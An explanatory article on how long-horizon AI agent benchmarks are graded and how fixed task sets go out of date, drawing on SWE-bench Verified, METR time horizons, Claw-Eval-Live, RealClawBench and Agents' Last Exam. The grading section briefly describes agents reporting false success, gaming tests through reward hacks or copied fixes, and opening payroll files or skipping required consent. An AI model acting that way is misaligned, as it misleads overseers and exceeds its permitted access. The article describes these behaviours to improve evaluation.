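# Long-horizon agent benchmarks: evolving task sets and grading of intermediate steps

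## What an agent benchmark measures and what its grader can see

An agent benchmark is a standard set of jobs for testing AI systems that act on computers as well as answer questions. It gives the system a job, such as repairing a program or changing an airline booking, and the tools to do it, then scores the result. Older tests of language models pose a question and mark the reply. Developers use agent benchmark scores to compare models, and companies use them to decide which work to give to agents. How useful a score is for either purpose depends on how it is calculated, and benchmarks differ considerably in their methods.

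An *agent* is a language model that acts over many steps by calling tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. The model itself only produces text, including its requests to use tools. Each request is a *tool call*, usually the name of a function and a few arguments, such as `search_invoices(customer="Harlow Foods")`. The software around the model, called the *harness* (or, by some groups, the scaffold), lists the available tools for the model, runs each tool call, adds the result to the model's input, and repeats the loop until the model stops or reaches a limit. A score therefore depends on both the model and the harness. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 300 tasks, ran 14 models in one harness with no prompts or retry rules specific to any model, so that differences in score would come from the models.

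A small office job illustrates the remaining parts. A sales manager tells the agent that a customer, Harlow Foods, is due for renewal. She asks it to look at the customer's account, invoices and support tickets, write her a memo on whether to offer a discount, and put a call in her calendar for Thursday at 10 a.m. To turn this into a benchmark task, an author builds simulated versions of the customer database, accounting system, helpdesk and calendar, and loads them with a contract that ends on June 30, one overdue invoice, and two open complaints about late deliveries. This prepared data is the task's *fixture*. Because the author wrote it, they know what a correct memo must contain.

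The *trajectory* is the full sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results in one run. The *final response* is the last message the agent gives the manager. The *grader* turns a finished run into a score, and may be a short program, a language model with written criteria, a person, or some mixture. A *release* is a dated version of the benchmark whose tasks, data and graders stay fixed, so that models tested months apart are given the same test.

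### What makes a task long

"Long-horizon" has no agreed threshold. The Harlow job might take five to ten tool calls, and *Claw-Eval-Live* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of office workflows and computer repairs, gives the agent 24 turns by default on its workflow tasks. The number of steps is the obvious measure, but it depends on the agent as much as on the task. One agent might open twenty invoices one after another, while another writes a script that reads all twenty in a single call.

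METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, measures length in skilled-human time instead. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the method. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve for the chance of success:

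*P*(success) = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon.

Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, in large part, according to METR, because they take fewer actions, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours. An agent's success rate also varies among tasks of similar length, so the horizon does not imply a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent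 on the rest.

METR also requires the parts of a long task to depend on one another. A thousand one-hour math problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because they could be split among a thousand solvers. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier fixes. This also matters for grading, because an early mistake can affect all the later work, and a long run has many points where something can go wrong without showing in the final result.

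Agents have improved very fast on METR's measure. In March 2025 the best public model had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November 2026, using tasks far longer than those in the original set. By then, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the best models could finish tasks that take a person several working days, and that length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The exact figures are less certain than the trend. Faisal points out that the human times in the new set are mostly estimates, since few people will spend several days on a task just to provide a baseline.

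That result also applies to tasks whose success a program can check. METR tried some tasks that a program can't check, and models did much worse. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

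Some of this gap must come from the tasks, which are messier and require taste, and some comes from the grading. METR had already found that agents score substantially lower when their work is graded as a whole than when it is graded by an algorithm with fixed tests. The same work can pass one grader and fail another, so the quality of each task's check limits how informative a time horizon is.

### The evidence behind a score

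*Final-response grading* scores a run from the request and the final response alone. *State grading* scores it from what the run left behind, such as database records, files or test results. *Process-level grading* also uses evidence of the intermediate steps, namely which tools the agent called, in what order, and what they returned. In practice, it nearly always supplements a check of the end state.

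Suppose the manager's agent delivers its memo in the final response, and consider some of the ways the Harlow job could go wrong.

| What happened in the run | Final-response grading | State grading | Process-level grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The memo describes the overdue invoice as paid | Catches it, given an answer key from the fixture | Misses it, unless the agent also saved the memo as a file | Catches it, and shows whether the agent misread the invoice or never opened it |
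| The calendar call returned an error, and the agent reported the entry as made | Misses it | Catches it: the calendar is empty | Catches it |
| The entry is for 10 p.m. | Misses it, unless the agent repeats the time | Catches it | Catches it |
| The agent never opened the helpdesk and guessed, correctly, that there were complaints about deliveries | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
| The agent first invited the wrong customer, then deleted the entry | Misses it | Misses it, unless the grader also examines sent invitations | Catches it |
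| The agent opened payroll files on the way | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it, if someone wrote a check for it |

The failed calendar call is an example of *false success*, a run in which the agent reports completing a task that it did not complete. Final-response grading can rarely detect this because it relies on the agent's own account. Li and colleagues make the same criticism of office benchmarks in general, noting that a fluent report can hide a missing update, an edit to the wrong file, or a recommendation based on the wrong records.

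State grading fixes that, but it doesn't capture what an agent read. Looking something up ordinarily changes no records, unlike creating a calendar entry, so an agent that studied the support tickets and one that ignored them leave identical systems behind. The end state therefore shows very little of a job that consists mostly of finding things out, as a great deal of office work does.

How the agent got there matters even when the memo and calendar entry are correct, though the manager may not care. The guess about complaints matters because people use benchmark scores to predict how an agent will do on other jobs. The next customer's tickets will be about something else, and an agent that does not read them will be wrong. The payroll files and the stray invitation matter more directly, because they are harms in themselves, whatever the memo looks like. Researchers call a run a *corrupt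 success* when it reaches the required end state by breaking the required procedure.

The objection is a strong one against graders that require a single route. If the account record already summarizes the open complaints, a sensible agent might read them there, and a check that requires a call to the helpdesk would fail a good run. Process-level grading can only be as good as someone's judgment about which steps the job needs. It is also limited because the record of a call proves that the agent retrieved a ticket, but not that the ticket influenced the memo.

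### From checked answers to checked records

Several of the best-known agent benchmarks have never graded only the final response, although many people believe that agent benchmarks did so until very recently.

A group at Carnegie Mellon University released WebArena in July 2023, with 812 tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop, a discussion forum and a code-hosting service. Its grader compares the agent's answer with a reference when the task is to find information, and inspects the site afterwards when the task is to change something, such as by adding a forum post. Researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago released SWE-bench in October 2023. Each of its tasks is a real issue from a software project on GitHub. The agent edits the code, and the grade depends only on the project's own tests, not on anything the agent writes about its work. The tests include those that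 the human fix made pass and those that passed before and should still pass.

GAIA followed in November 2023, from a team that included researchers at Meta and Hugging Face, and it grades only the final response. Its questions require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning, but each has one short factual answer, which the grader compares with the agent's. Short answers are easy to mark and leave little room for dispute, and when the answer is something like a date or a sum, getting it right is fairly strong evidence that the agent did the research. The method does not work well for a job like the Harlow memo, where most of the value is in records that the answer only describes.

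In June 2024 the company Sierra released τ-bench, in which the agent works as a customer-service representative for a shop or an airline. The agent must follow a written policy, and a second language model plays the customer. At the end, the grader compares the database with the one a correct run would have produced and checks that the agent gave the customer the required facts. TheAgentCompany, released in December 2024 by another group centered at Carnegie Mellon, simulates a small software firm with its own chat, file storage and code hosting. It splits each job into checkpoints and gives partial credit for them, so part of the grade depends on intermediate steps.

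So running tests and comparing databases both check much more than the final response, but neither checks the steps the agent took. SWE-bench's tests pass whether an agent works out the bug or copies the eventual fix from the project's version history, because the resulting code is the same. The policy in τ-bench requires the agent to get the customer's explicit agreement before it changes a booking, but if the agent makes the right change without asking, the database still matches and the run passes.

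Ye and colleagues write that many benchmarks verify only a model's "output", but this loose term adds to the confusion because it can mean either a closing message or a repaired codebase. They also rate existing benchmarks on whether their grading can be audited at the trajectory level, giving GAIA no credit, SWE-bench and WebArena partial credit, and τ-bench full credit. Full credit seems too generous for τ-bench. Its database comparison captures the combined effect of everything the agent wrote to the database, which is more than most graders capture, but it doesn't show the order of events or what the agent read and asked beforehand.

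METR's practice suggests that people who depend on automatic tests do not fully trust them. Its tasks have success criteria that a program can evaluate, but after each set of runs METR also searches the trajectories for reward hacks, which are runs that passed the test in a way its author did not intend. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then examine them and decide whether to change the scores. The time horizons therefore depend on both state grading and a partial reading of the process. That reading is slow, and METR says a whole evaluation takes one to two weeks or more, while the runs alone would take about a day if nothing broke.

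Any such benchmark can fail in two independent ways. Its tasks may no longer represent the work people want agents to do, or its score may not show that the agent did the work. Li and colleagues find fault with existing benchmarks on both counts. A grader could record every step of the Harlow job and check it perfectly years after companies had stopped giving agents jobs like it, while a benchmark that drew its jobs from last month's requests could still credit an agent for a calendar entry that does not exist.

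## How a fixed task set goes out of date

A fixed release gives every model the same test, but the meaning of a score can change even if the release doesn't. Tasks and their solutions turn up in training data, models reach the top of the scale, and people start wanting agents to do different work. Some tasks depend on prices, web pages or software versions that later change. Users also discover that some tasks were faulty from the start.

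A remedy for one of these causes often does nothing for another. Harder tasks do not help if their solutions are on the public web, and hiding the tasks to prevent leaks makes it harder for outsiders to find the faulty ones.

### The end of SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, which had leaks, faulty tasks and slowing score gains near the top of the scale at the same time. OpenAI published it in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench, because some of the original tasks were vague or had tests that could fail a correct fix. Experienced software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, three engineers to a task, and OpenAI kept 500. The score became a standard figure in announcements of new models. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting it and asked other developers to do the same.

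OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the benchmark's tasks. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. The audit covered 138 tasks, 27.6% of the set, that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported.

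The audit found serious problems in 59.4% of the tasks it examined. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and enforced details that a correct fix did not need. For example, the tests for a change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the task description, so a working fix that uses a different name fails immediately. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for behavior not specified in the description. One task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests come from a code change that fixed three, and models often fixed the described bug and failed on the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

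The 59.4% covers only the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones that a good model often failed. Faulty tasks are more common in that group, so the figure can't be used as an error rate for the whole benchmark. It comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500, and the true share is higher if any of the unaudited tasks are also faulty. Even 16.4% is well above the 5–10% that Epoch AI had estimated earlier. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, now carries the label "Flawed". The label is part of Benchmark Reviews, an auditing project that Epoch AI launched in October 2026, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

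These tasks were faulty from the start, but they count as a form of ageing because they matter more as models improve. When the best model failed half of the benchmark, the 82 faulty tasks could explain at most a third of its failures. A model that scores 80.9% fails about 96 tasks, and the faulty ones could explain most of those failures.

### Leaks into training data

OpenAI first noticed signs of leaks in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description does not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included a correct guess that the parameter was added around Django 4.1.

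If leaks explain all 31, they account for 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had gained in six months. This suggests that leaks can be large enough to matter when two models are a few points apart. It doesn't show that the six-month gain came from leaks, because earlier models may have benefited from them too.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question a chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the set. GPT-5 had the reference solution and up to 15 turns to try different approaches. One model judged how much task-specific information came back, and another checked the worst cases to make sure GPT-5 had not given away the answer. For some tasks, all three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description. Gemini 3 Flash did so from the task's identifier alone. OpenAI published examples but no count of affected tasks, so the evidence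 shows that tasks leaked into models from three companies, but not how much the leaks inflated any model's score.

Leaks and faulty tests make each other worse. If a test requires a name that the task doesn't state, a capable model that has never seen the project's fix will usually fail, while a weaker model that has seen it will usually pass. OpenAI found evidence of this pattern and concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training.

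Repairing the tests would not undo a leak, so leaks have to be prevented beforehand. OpenAI recommends password-protecting published tasks and adding canary strings, which are unique markers that let developers find benchmark files and remove them from training data. It also wants more benchmarks with privately written tasks, though it admits these take a lot of resources. Epoch AI blocks network access during its runs and deletes the part of each project's version history that contains the human fix. Epoch AI's precautions are sensible, but they only stop an agent from looking up the answer during the run and don't affect what the model learned earlier.

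### Faulty tasks in the replacement

In February OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks, but it withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the pass rate of leading models on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which AI agents investigated with access to the code. A researcher made the final decisions and found 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the set). Software engineers, working five to a task, put the number at 249 (34.1%).

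A pass rate of 80.3% is higher than those counts would suggest. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 72.6%. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass, but these make up only 4.1% of the benchmark by the agents' count and 9.4% by the engineers'. Including them brings the total to between 75% and 77%. The rest of the score must have come from tasks that the models passed despite overly strict tests or missing or misleading instructions. The models may have guessed the hidden requirements from the surrounding code, or they may have already seen the fix. OpenAI had found leaks in SWE-bench Pro as well, though they were fewer and milder.

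Both benchmarks took their tests from the histories of software projects. Programmers write these tests to check one particular change whose names and file locations are already settled. In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) examined SWE-Milestone, a coding benchmark with 98 graded milestones, and found that 25 of them had at least one test that depended on a name or file path that the description did not state and the agent could not infer. Units of code with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for comparable units without one.

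Ding also compared four other benchmarks. The problem affected at least a third of the tasks in benchmarks whose descriptions were release notes or AI-written summaries, and almost none in benchmarks whose authors had screened the tasks or written them for their tests. Much of this kind of ageing therefore looks avoidable.

Tests can also be too lenient. For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed AI-written fixes and would have rejected many that pass the tests. The review was small, covering only 95 of the 500 tasks, but it means that nobody can correct an old score just by adding back the points lost to overly strict tests.

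Finding faulty tasks and fixing or removing them is getting easier. One screening method flags questions that unusually many models get wrong, then has a language model examine them before a person does. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* reports that 84% of the questions it flagged across nine benchmarks were faulty. That figure doesn't show how many faulty questions the method missed. Because the method looks for questions that models get wrong, it is also unlikely to find tests that pass bad work.

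Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" for anyone who publishes a ranking. The trail would include audit results, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset. The rule is good, but publishing a test's hidden requirements task by task gives future models more of the answer, so an audit trail for a benchmark still in use may have to describe some of the benchmark's faults in general terms.

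### Scores at the ceiling

Even a benchmark without faults or leaks can stop being informative when models become too good for it. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Self-Evolving Agent Benchmarks* that the top agents had passed 90% on GAIA, a set of research questions with short factual answers. Near the top of the scale, a large improvement in ability can raise the score only slightly, and the ranking of the leading models depends on a handful of tasks.

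Faulty tasks also make it hard to tell how high a model can realistically score. On SWE-bench Verified, a model that solved everything except the 82 faulty tasks would score 83.6%, so a score of 80.9% was much closer to the practical limit than it looked. The slow rise in scores in early 2026 was therefore weak evidence that models had stopped improving at programming, and METR's time horizons kept lengthening over the same period.

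Part of a benchmark can reach its ceiling long before the whole does. In the first release of Claw-Eval-Live, three models passed all 18 tasks that involve repairing files and programs in a local workspace, and every model passed at least 72.2% of them. On the 87 tasks that use simulated business services, the best model passed 59.8%. Overall scores could still rise substantially, but the workspace tasks could no longer separate the strongest models.

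Only harder tasks solve this problem, and they get more expensive to write as models improve. A speaker on Epoch AI's podcast episode *Are AI Benchmarks Doomed* thought people would probably pay for them, because knowing what AI can do becomes more important as it grows more powerful. Guo and colleagues hope to cut the cost by having agents turn old tasks into harder ones.

### When the world changes

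A user might ask an agent to find a bag under $75 suitable for a full day of backpacking. Many bags qualify, and a stored list of acceptable answers can become wrong when a shop changes a price. Benchmarks with stored answers have therefore often favored questions whose answers stay the same, which leaves out many requests that people actually make.

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fixes the grading criteria but leaves the answer open. Its 77 tasks include comparing products, planning trips and doing research, and the agent must cite a web page for its factual claims. At grading time, the grader fetches those pages and checks whether they support the claims. Programs check details such as arithmetic and file formats, and a language model then uses all these findings to score each part of the work.

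This design let Huang and colleagues measure ageing directly. They graded one fixed set of agent outputs, covering all 77 tasks, three times against the live web. The average score was 68.98% at first, 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30. The grader is consistent, since five gradings of another fixed set of outputs all fell between 85.52% and 86.26%. Changes to the web therefore account for nearly all of the drop.

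It is less clear what had changed on the web. A price may have risen, which makes a recommendation worse for anyone who follows it. Or a page may have moved or started blocking automated visitors, and the recommendation may still be just as good. When the grader cannot reach a page, it treats the claim as unverified rather than false, but the model that sets the final scores receives that finding and may still deduct points.

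Huang and colleagues also ran three agents twice, 30 days apart, and graded each round promptly. The scores did not fall systematically, and the agents ranked in the same order both times. On individual tasks, 299 of 342 pairwise orderings (87.4%) were the same in both rounds. The other 43 might reflect changes on the web or normal variation between an agent's runs, and the comparison can't separate the two. Three agents is a small sample, but it seems safe to conclude that tasks can remain usable for at least a month with live grading while outputs go stale, and therefore that two models' scores are comparable only if both models are run and graded at about the same time.

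A benchmark can avoid the problem by simulating its own environment, as in the Harlow example, but the software it runs on still ages. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because they do not run reliably on its systems. Some have tests that need network access, for example, and others depend on incompatible versions of other software. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. So for a while, different organizations used slightly different subsets of the standard 500 tasks, though Epoch AI calculates that its own omissions would move a typical score by only about a tenth of a point.

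### When people want different work

The tasks may all still be sound while their proportions are wrong. A benchmark's overall score is a weighted sum:

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

Here *p*ₖ is the model's pass rate on tasks of type *k*, *w*ₖ is the weight of type *k* in the total, and the weights add up to 1. Most benchmarks set no explicit weights. They count every task once, so each type's weight is whatever share of the tasks it happens to make up.

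Claw-Eval-Live shows that a model's rank can depend on the mix of tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, each passed 65 of its 105 tasks. Sonnet passed 47 of the 87 service tasks and all 18 workspace tasks, while GLM-5 passed 48 and 17. Claude Opus 4.6, the overall leader, passed 52 and 18.

| Weight on service tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
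|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54.0% | 55.2% | 59.8% |
| 82.9% (87 of 105, as released) | 61.9% | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 77.0% | 74.8% | 79.9% |

Sonnet and GLM-5 tie only at the released mix of tasks. On these numbers, a company that mainly wants help with business systems would prefer GLM-5, and one that needs more workspace repairs would prefer Sonnet. But each lead rests on a single task, so another run could easily reverse it.

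Opus stays ahead in every row because neither of the other models beats it on either type of task. Reweighting can reverse the order of two models only if each does better on one of the types. But Opus's score ranges from 59.8% to 79.9% depending on the mix of tasks. A changing mix is therefore a bigger problem for someone estimating how much of their work an agent can do than for someone choosing the best agent.

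Li and colleagues believe that benchmarks for office work drift away from real demand more in their mix of tasks than in any single task. That is plausible, since companies adopt new software and automate one kind of job before another. But Li and colleagues have published only one release so far, so they cannot yet measure how fast the mix of real work changes.

Reweighting is the easiest remedy in this section because it needs no new tasks or runs, only separate results for each type of task. But at equal weights, each of the 18 workspace tasks is worth 2.8 points and each service task 0.6, so a few chance failures on workspace tasks can change the total a lot. And if people start wanting a kind of work that the benchmark doesn't contain, someone has to write new tasks, because there is no pass rate to reweight.

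### The case for keeping tasks fixed

Despite these problems, a fixed task set makes models easier to compare than one that constantly changes. If a new model scores ten points higher than last year's on a different set of tasks, the model may be better or the tasks may be easier, and it's impossible to tell which from the scores alone. A fixed set also lets other people repeat a result and trace a surprising score to particular tasks. OpenAI's audits depended on having a fixed set, because it could run o3 64 times on the same tasks and then give those tasks to engineers.

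Measuring long-term progress also requires stable task sets. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time. The scale is easier to interpret if a score on each benchmark means the same thing from year to year.

Keeping the tasks fixed does not guarantee comparable scores. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, its task environments, and its limits on how much text a model could use. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose significantly, though the models and tasks were the same. Epoch AI had to retest key models, and its main chart now excludes results from before the upgrade. Changing the tasks also requires retesting old models before comparing them with new ones.

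Rankings also seem to stay accurate longer than scores. When Ding removed the affected tests from SWE-Milestone, scores within individual projects shifted but the overall ranking stayed the same. An old benchmark can therefore still indicate fairly well which of two models is better, even after its scores no longer reflect what either can do. Leaks are the main exception, because one model may have seen far more of the answers than another.

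Li and colleagues hold changes to Claw-Eval-Live until its next release, so anyone can still rerun the test behind an old score.

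## Where new tasks come from

LiveCodeBench, a 2024 benchmark, had perhaps the easiest way of getting new tasks. It collects programming problems from three contest websites as new contests appear and records each problem's date, so a tester can score a model only on problems released after the model's training data ends. Adding tasks takes little work because contest organizers already write the problems and tests for human contestants.

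Agent benchmarks have no ready supply of new tasks, because nobody regularly publishes office jobs with working copies of a company's systems and an answer key. Benchmark developers can find out what people want done, but they usually have to build the test environment, the tools and the grader themselves. They also have to choose whose work to copy, which limits what can be concluded from the score.

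### Download counts

Claw-Eval-Live begins with ClawHub, an online marketplace of add-ons for the open-source agent OpenClaw. Each add-on, called a *skill*, equips the agent for one kind of job, such as working in a terminal. For the first release, in April 2026, Li and colleagues took the 500 most popular skills and turned them into tasks in several steps.

They first sorted the skills into work patterns. Two skills belong to the same pattern if they serve the same goal, act on the same kind of material and need the same kind of access, whatever their names. The project page of Li and colleagues gives 33 patterns in six families. Each family then gets a weight:

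`w_f = (sum of r_p over the patterns p in family f) / (sum of r_p over all patterns p)`

Here `r_p` is pattern *p*'s share of the popularity signal, which in practice means downloads. Workspace repair, which means fixing files and programs on a local machine, got the largest weight, at 27.4%. Document work got 22.3% and research 11.8%. Li and colleagues estimate that only about 8% of the tasks in existing benchmarks are workspace repair, while about 33% are research.

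The weights determine how many *seeds* each family gets. A seed is a short specification of the user's goal, the systems involved and the evidence a grader would need. Li and colleagues used a language model to help expand 24 seeds into 178 candidate tasks, each with a prompt, tools, simulated services, prepared data and a grader. They cut the pool to 157 after trial runs with a few models, then chose 105 of those for the release. At each refresh, they plan to repeat the whole procedure with new download figures and leave the old release unchanged.

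The mix of released tasks doesn't fully match the weights. A weight of 27.4% would mean about 29 workspace tasks out of 105, but the release has 18, or 17.1%. The project page still gives workspace repair's share of the benchmark as 27%. Some workspace jobs may appear under other headings, because the families in the download data don't correspond exactly to those in the release. Filtering for difficulty also likely moved the mix away from the demand it was supposed to follow, since current models pass most workspace tasks and Li and colleagues drop any task that every trial model passes.

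It is also unclear how well downloads measure demand. Download counts are public, and a high count shows that many people thought a skill was worth installing. But Li and colleagues note that it doesn't measure how often people use the skill, how much the work is worth or how hard it is. People mostly need skills for jobs that the agent does poorly without them, so a very common job that agents already handle well might produce hardly any downloads. ClawHub's users also run OpenClaw, and are probably more technical than the sales and HR staff whose work fills much of the benchmark.

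Li and colleagues announced quarterly refreshes, with version 1.1 due in the third quarter of 2026 and version 1.2 in the fourth. No release after version 1.0 seems to have appeared by early December. The project page has a table of past demand, labeled as illustrative, in which no family changes faster than workspace repair, which grows from 22.1% to 27.4% over two quarters. That is under three percentage points a quarter, while one seed out of 24 is about four percentage points. On these figures, a single quarter's shift in demand would often be too small to move even one seed between families, so the lack of new releases may matter less than it seems to.

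### Logged requests

Benchmark designers can base tasks on what people have asked an agent to do, instead of guessing at demand. *RealClawBench* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses logs from an organization whose employees work with OpenClaw to inspect code, edit files and run commands. It turns selected sessions into tasks, each with a standalone instruction, a reconstructed workspace and a program that checks the result.

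Very few sessions made it through.

| Stage | Number left | What the step removed |
|---|---|---|
| Calls in the logs | 450,766 | |
| Sessions | 110,170 | Repeated calls within a session, and sessions with no real user message |
| Sessions with tools | 76,155 | Sessions in which the agent had no tools |
| Cleaned sessions | 40,713 | Scheduled jobs, system templates and messages between agents |
| Usable requests | 6,995 | Greetings, duplicates, unclear requests, bare requests to continue, and anything containing secrets |
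| Checkable requests | 5,260 | Failed or unclear sessions with no end state that a program could check |
| Draft tasks | 414 | Requests that Lv and colleagues did not sample or could not rebuild |
| Released tasks | 281 | Ambiguous, unstable or irreproducible tasks |

There is about one released task for every 271 sessions with tools. Even the selected requests needed a lot of work, because real requests rarely make sense on their own. For example, if an employee had asked for the same change in "the other file", Lv and colleagues had to name and recreate that file without hinting at the solution.

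Lv and colleagues checked whether such severe filtering had left the final tasks unlike the original requests. They compared the 281 tasks with the 76,155 sessions on task type and on the numbers of user messages, available tools and tool calls. They measured the differences with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 bits when two distributions are identical and 1 bit when they don't overlap. The largest divergence was 0.0448 bits, so the filtering changed these four distributions very little.

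The measures are coarse, though. Repairing a standalone script and repairing one that queries the company's billing system both count as code fixing, but the second job is much harder to rebuild outside the company. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that their process is more likely to remove or simplify jobs that depend on private services, passwords, graphical interfaces or unstable outside resources. They also removed jobs that require subjective or aesthetic judgment. The remaining jobs are a good sample of the self-contained, checkable work these employees wanted done.

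Using logs also creates privacy problems that download counts do not. The organization authorized the research use in advance, and the logs contain no outside customers. Human reviewers examined every task and rejected any they could not make safe without changing its meaning. Lv and colleagues then audited all 281 finished tasks for leftover names, passwords and company files, and found none. The raw logs remain private, as they should, so outsiders can't check how closely the tasks match them.

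Lv and colleagues tested whether the method could supply new tasks regularly by running it, with the same rules, on a separate set of later logs. The 11,638 sessions with tools in that set produced 34 tasks. At that rate, another 281 tasks would take about 96,000 sessions, so only an organization with heavy agent use could often renew a benchmark of this size. The cleaning step removed 70% of the later sessions, compared with 47% of the earlier ones. The share of remaining sessions that led to checkable requests was similar in both periods.

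The new tasks gave a somewhat different ranking. Claude Opus 4.7 led GPT-5.5 by 65.8% to 65.0% on the main set, but GPT-5.5 led by 71.6% to 61.8% on the 34 new tasks. Each new task counts for almost three percentage points, so the ten-point lead could come from three or four tasks. Lv and colleagues seem right to treat the small set as a sanity check.

They also compared the task types in several benchmarks with those in the later logs. RealClawBench was the closest, with a divergence of 0.120 bits, compared with 0.402 for Claw-Eval and 0.640 for SWE-bench. This is good evidence that demand inside one organization stayed fairly stable, but weak evidence that the other benchmarks are unrealistic, because both sets of logs come from the same organization and the task categories were designed for OpenClaw.

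### Experts' past projects

Much professional work does not appear in any agent's logs, either because agents can't do it yet or because nobody has tried. For *Agents' Last Exam*, a group led from the University of California, Berkeley asked people who do such work to contribute tasks. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) report that more than 250 professionals took part. Contributors submit finished projects that took them days or weeks. The benchmark divides computer-based work into 55 fields, based on the US government's classification of occupations, and has tasks in all of them.

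A contributor supplies a description, the input files, the software, the expected result and a way to evaluate it. Reviewers then give a verdict like those at an academic conference, from "major revision" to "strong accept". Engineers turn accepted projects into runnable tasks and test them. Finally, a committee of experts checks that the reference answer is correct, that the instructions contain enough context, and that the grader is neither impossibly strict nor too easy to satisfy. This last check targets the faults that OpenAI later found in SWE-bench Pro.

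The admission rules favor long jobs with checkable results. Moving a running cheetah from one video into another qualifies because the agent must track the animal, cut it out and match the colors. Applying a color filter is too small a job. Designing a role-playing game with monsters is large enough but is excluded because it has no correct answer. Recreating an existing game qualifies, since a program can compare the two games' maps and characters. But clients ask for new games far more often than for exact copies, so the rules make the task set less realistic, even though the tasks come from professionals.

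At publication the benchmark had 1,490 tasks, counting variants of the same job with different inputs. About 150 were public, 1,017 were private and 323 were still waiting for the final check. Sun and colleagues plan to move private tasks into the public set from time to time, retire older ones, and add new fields and jobs to the pool. If they replaced the whole public set each time, the existing private tasks would last fewer than seven rounds, so the method depends on experts continuing to contribute.

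It is also expensive to run. One attempt at a task costs $3 to $10 on average. One pass through the public tasks cost about $570 for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness and about $2,400 for Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code. Each refresh multiplies this cost because the older models need retesting too.

GPT-5.5 had the best result at publication, passing 24.0% of the public tasks and none of the 38 hardest. Scores have risen a lot since then. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a leaderboard for a revised version with 122 public tasks, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first at 45.9%, followed by Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5, both at 43.4%, and GPT-6 Astra at 42.6%.

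Some of that rise probably comes from the revision. On the earlier version, Snorkel AI listed Opus 5.5 at 38.2% and GPT-6 Astra at 34.2%, which match 58 and 52 passes out of the 152 public tasks in the original evaluation. Their new percentages match 53 and 52 passes out of 122, so neither model seems to have passed more tasks than before, and their pass rates rose because there were fewer tasks. This would fit a revision that removed faulty tasks nearly every model failed, though the two sets of runs may also have used different settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's 45.9% corresponds to 56 passes, which would be 36.8% of the original 152, still a large improvement on 24.0% in about five months.

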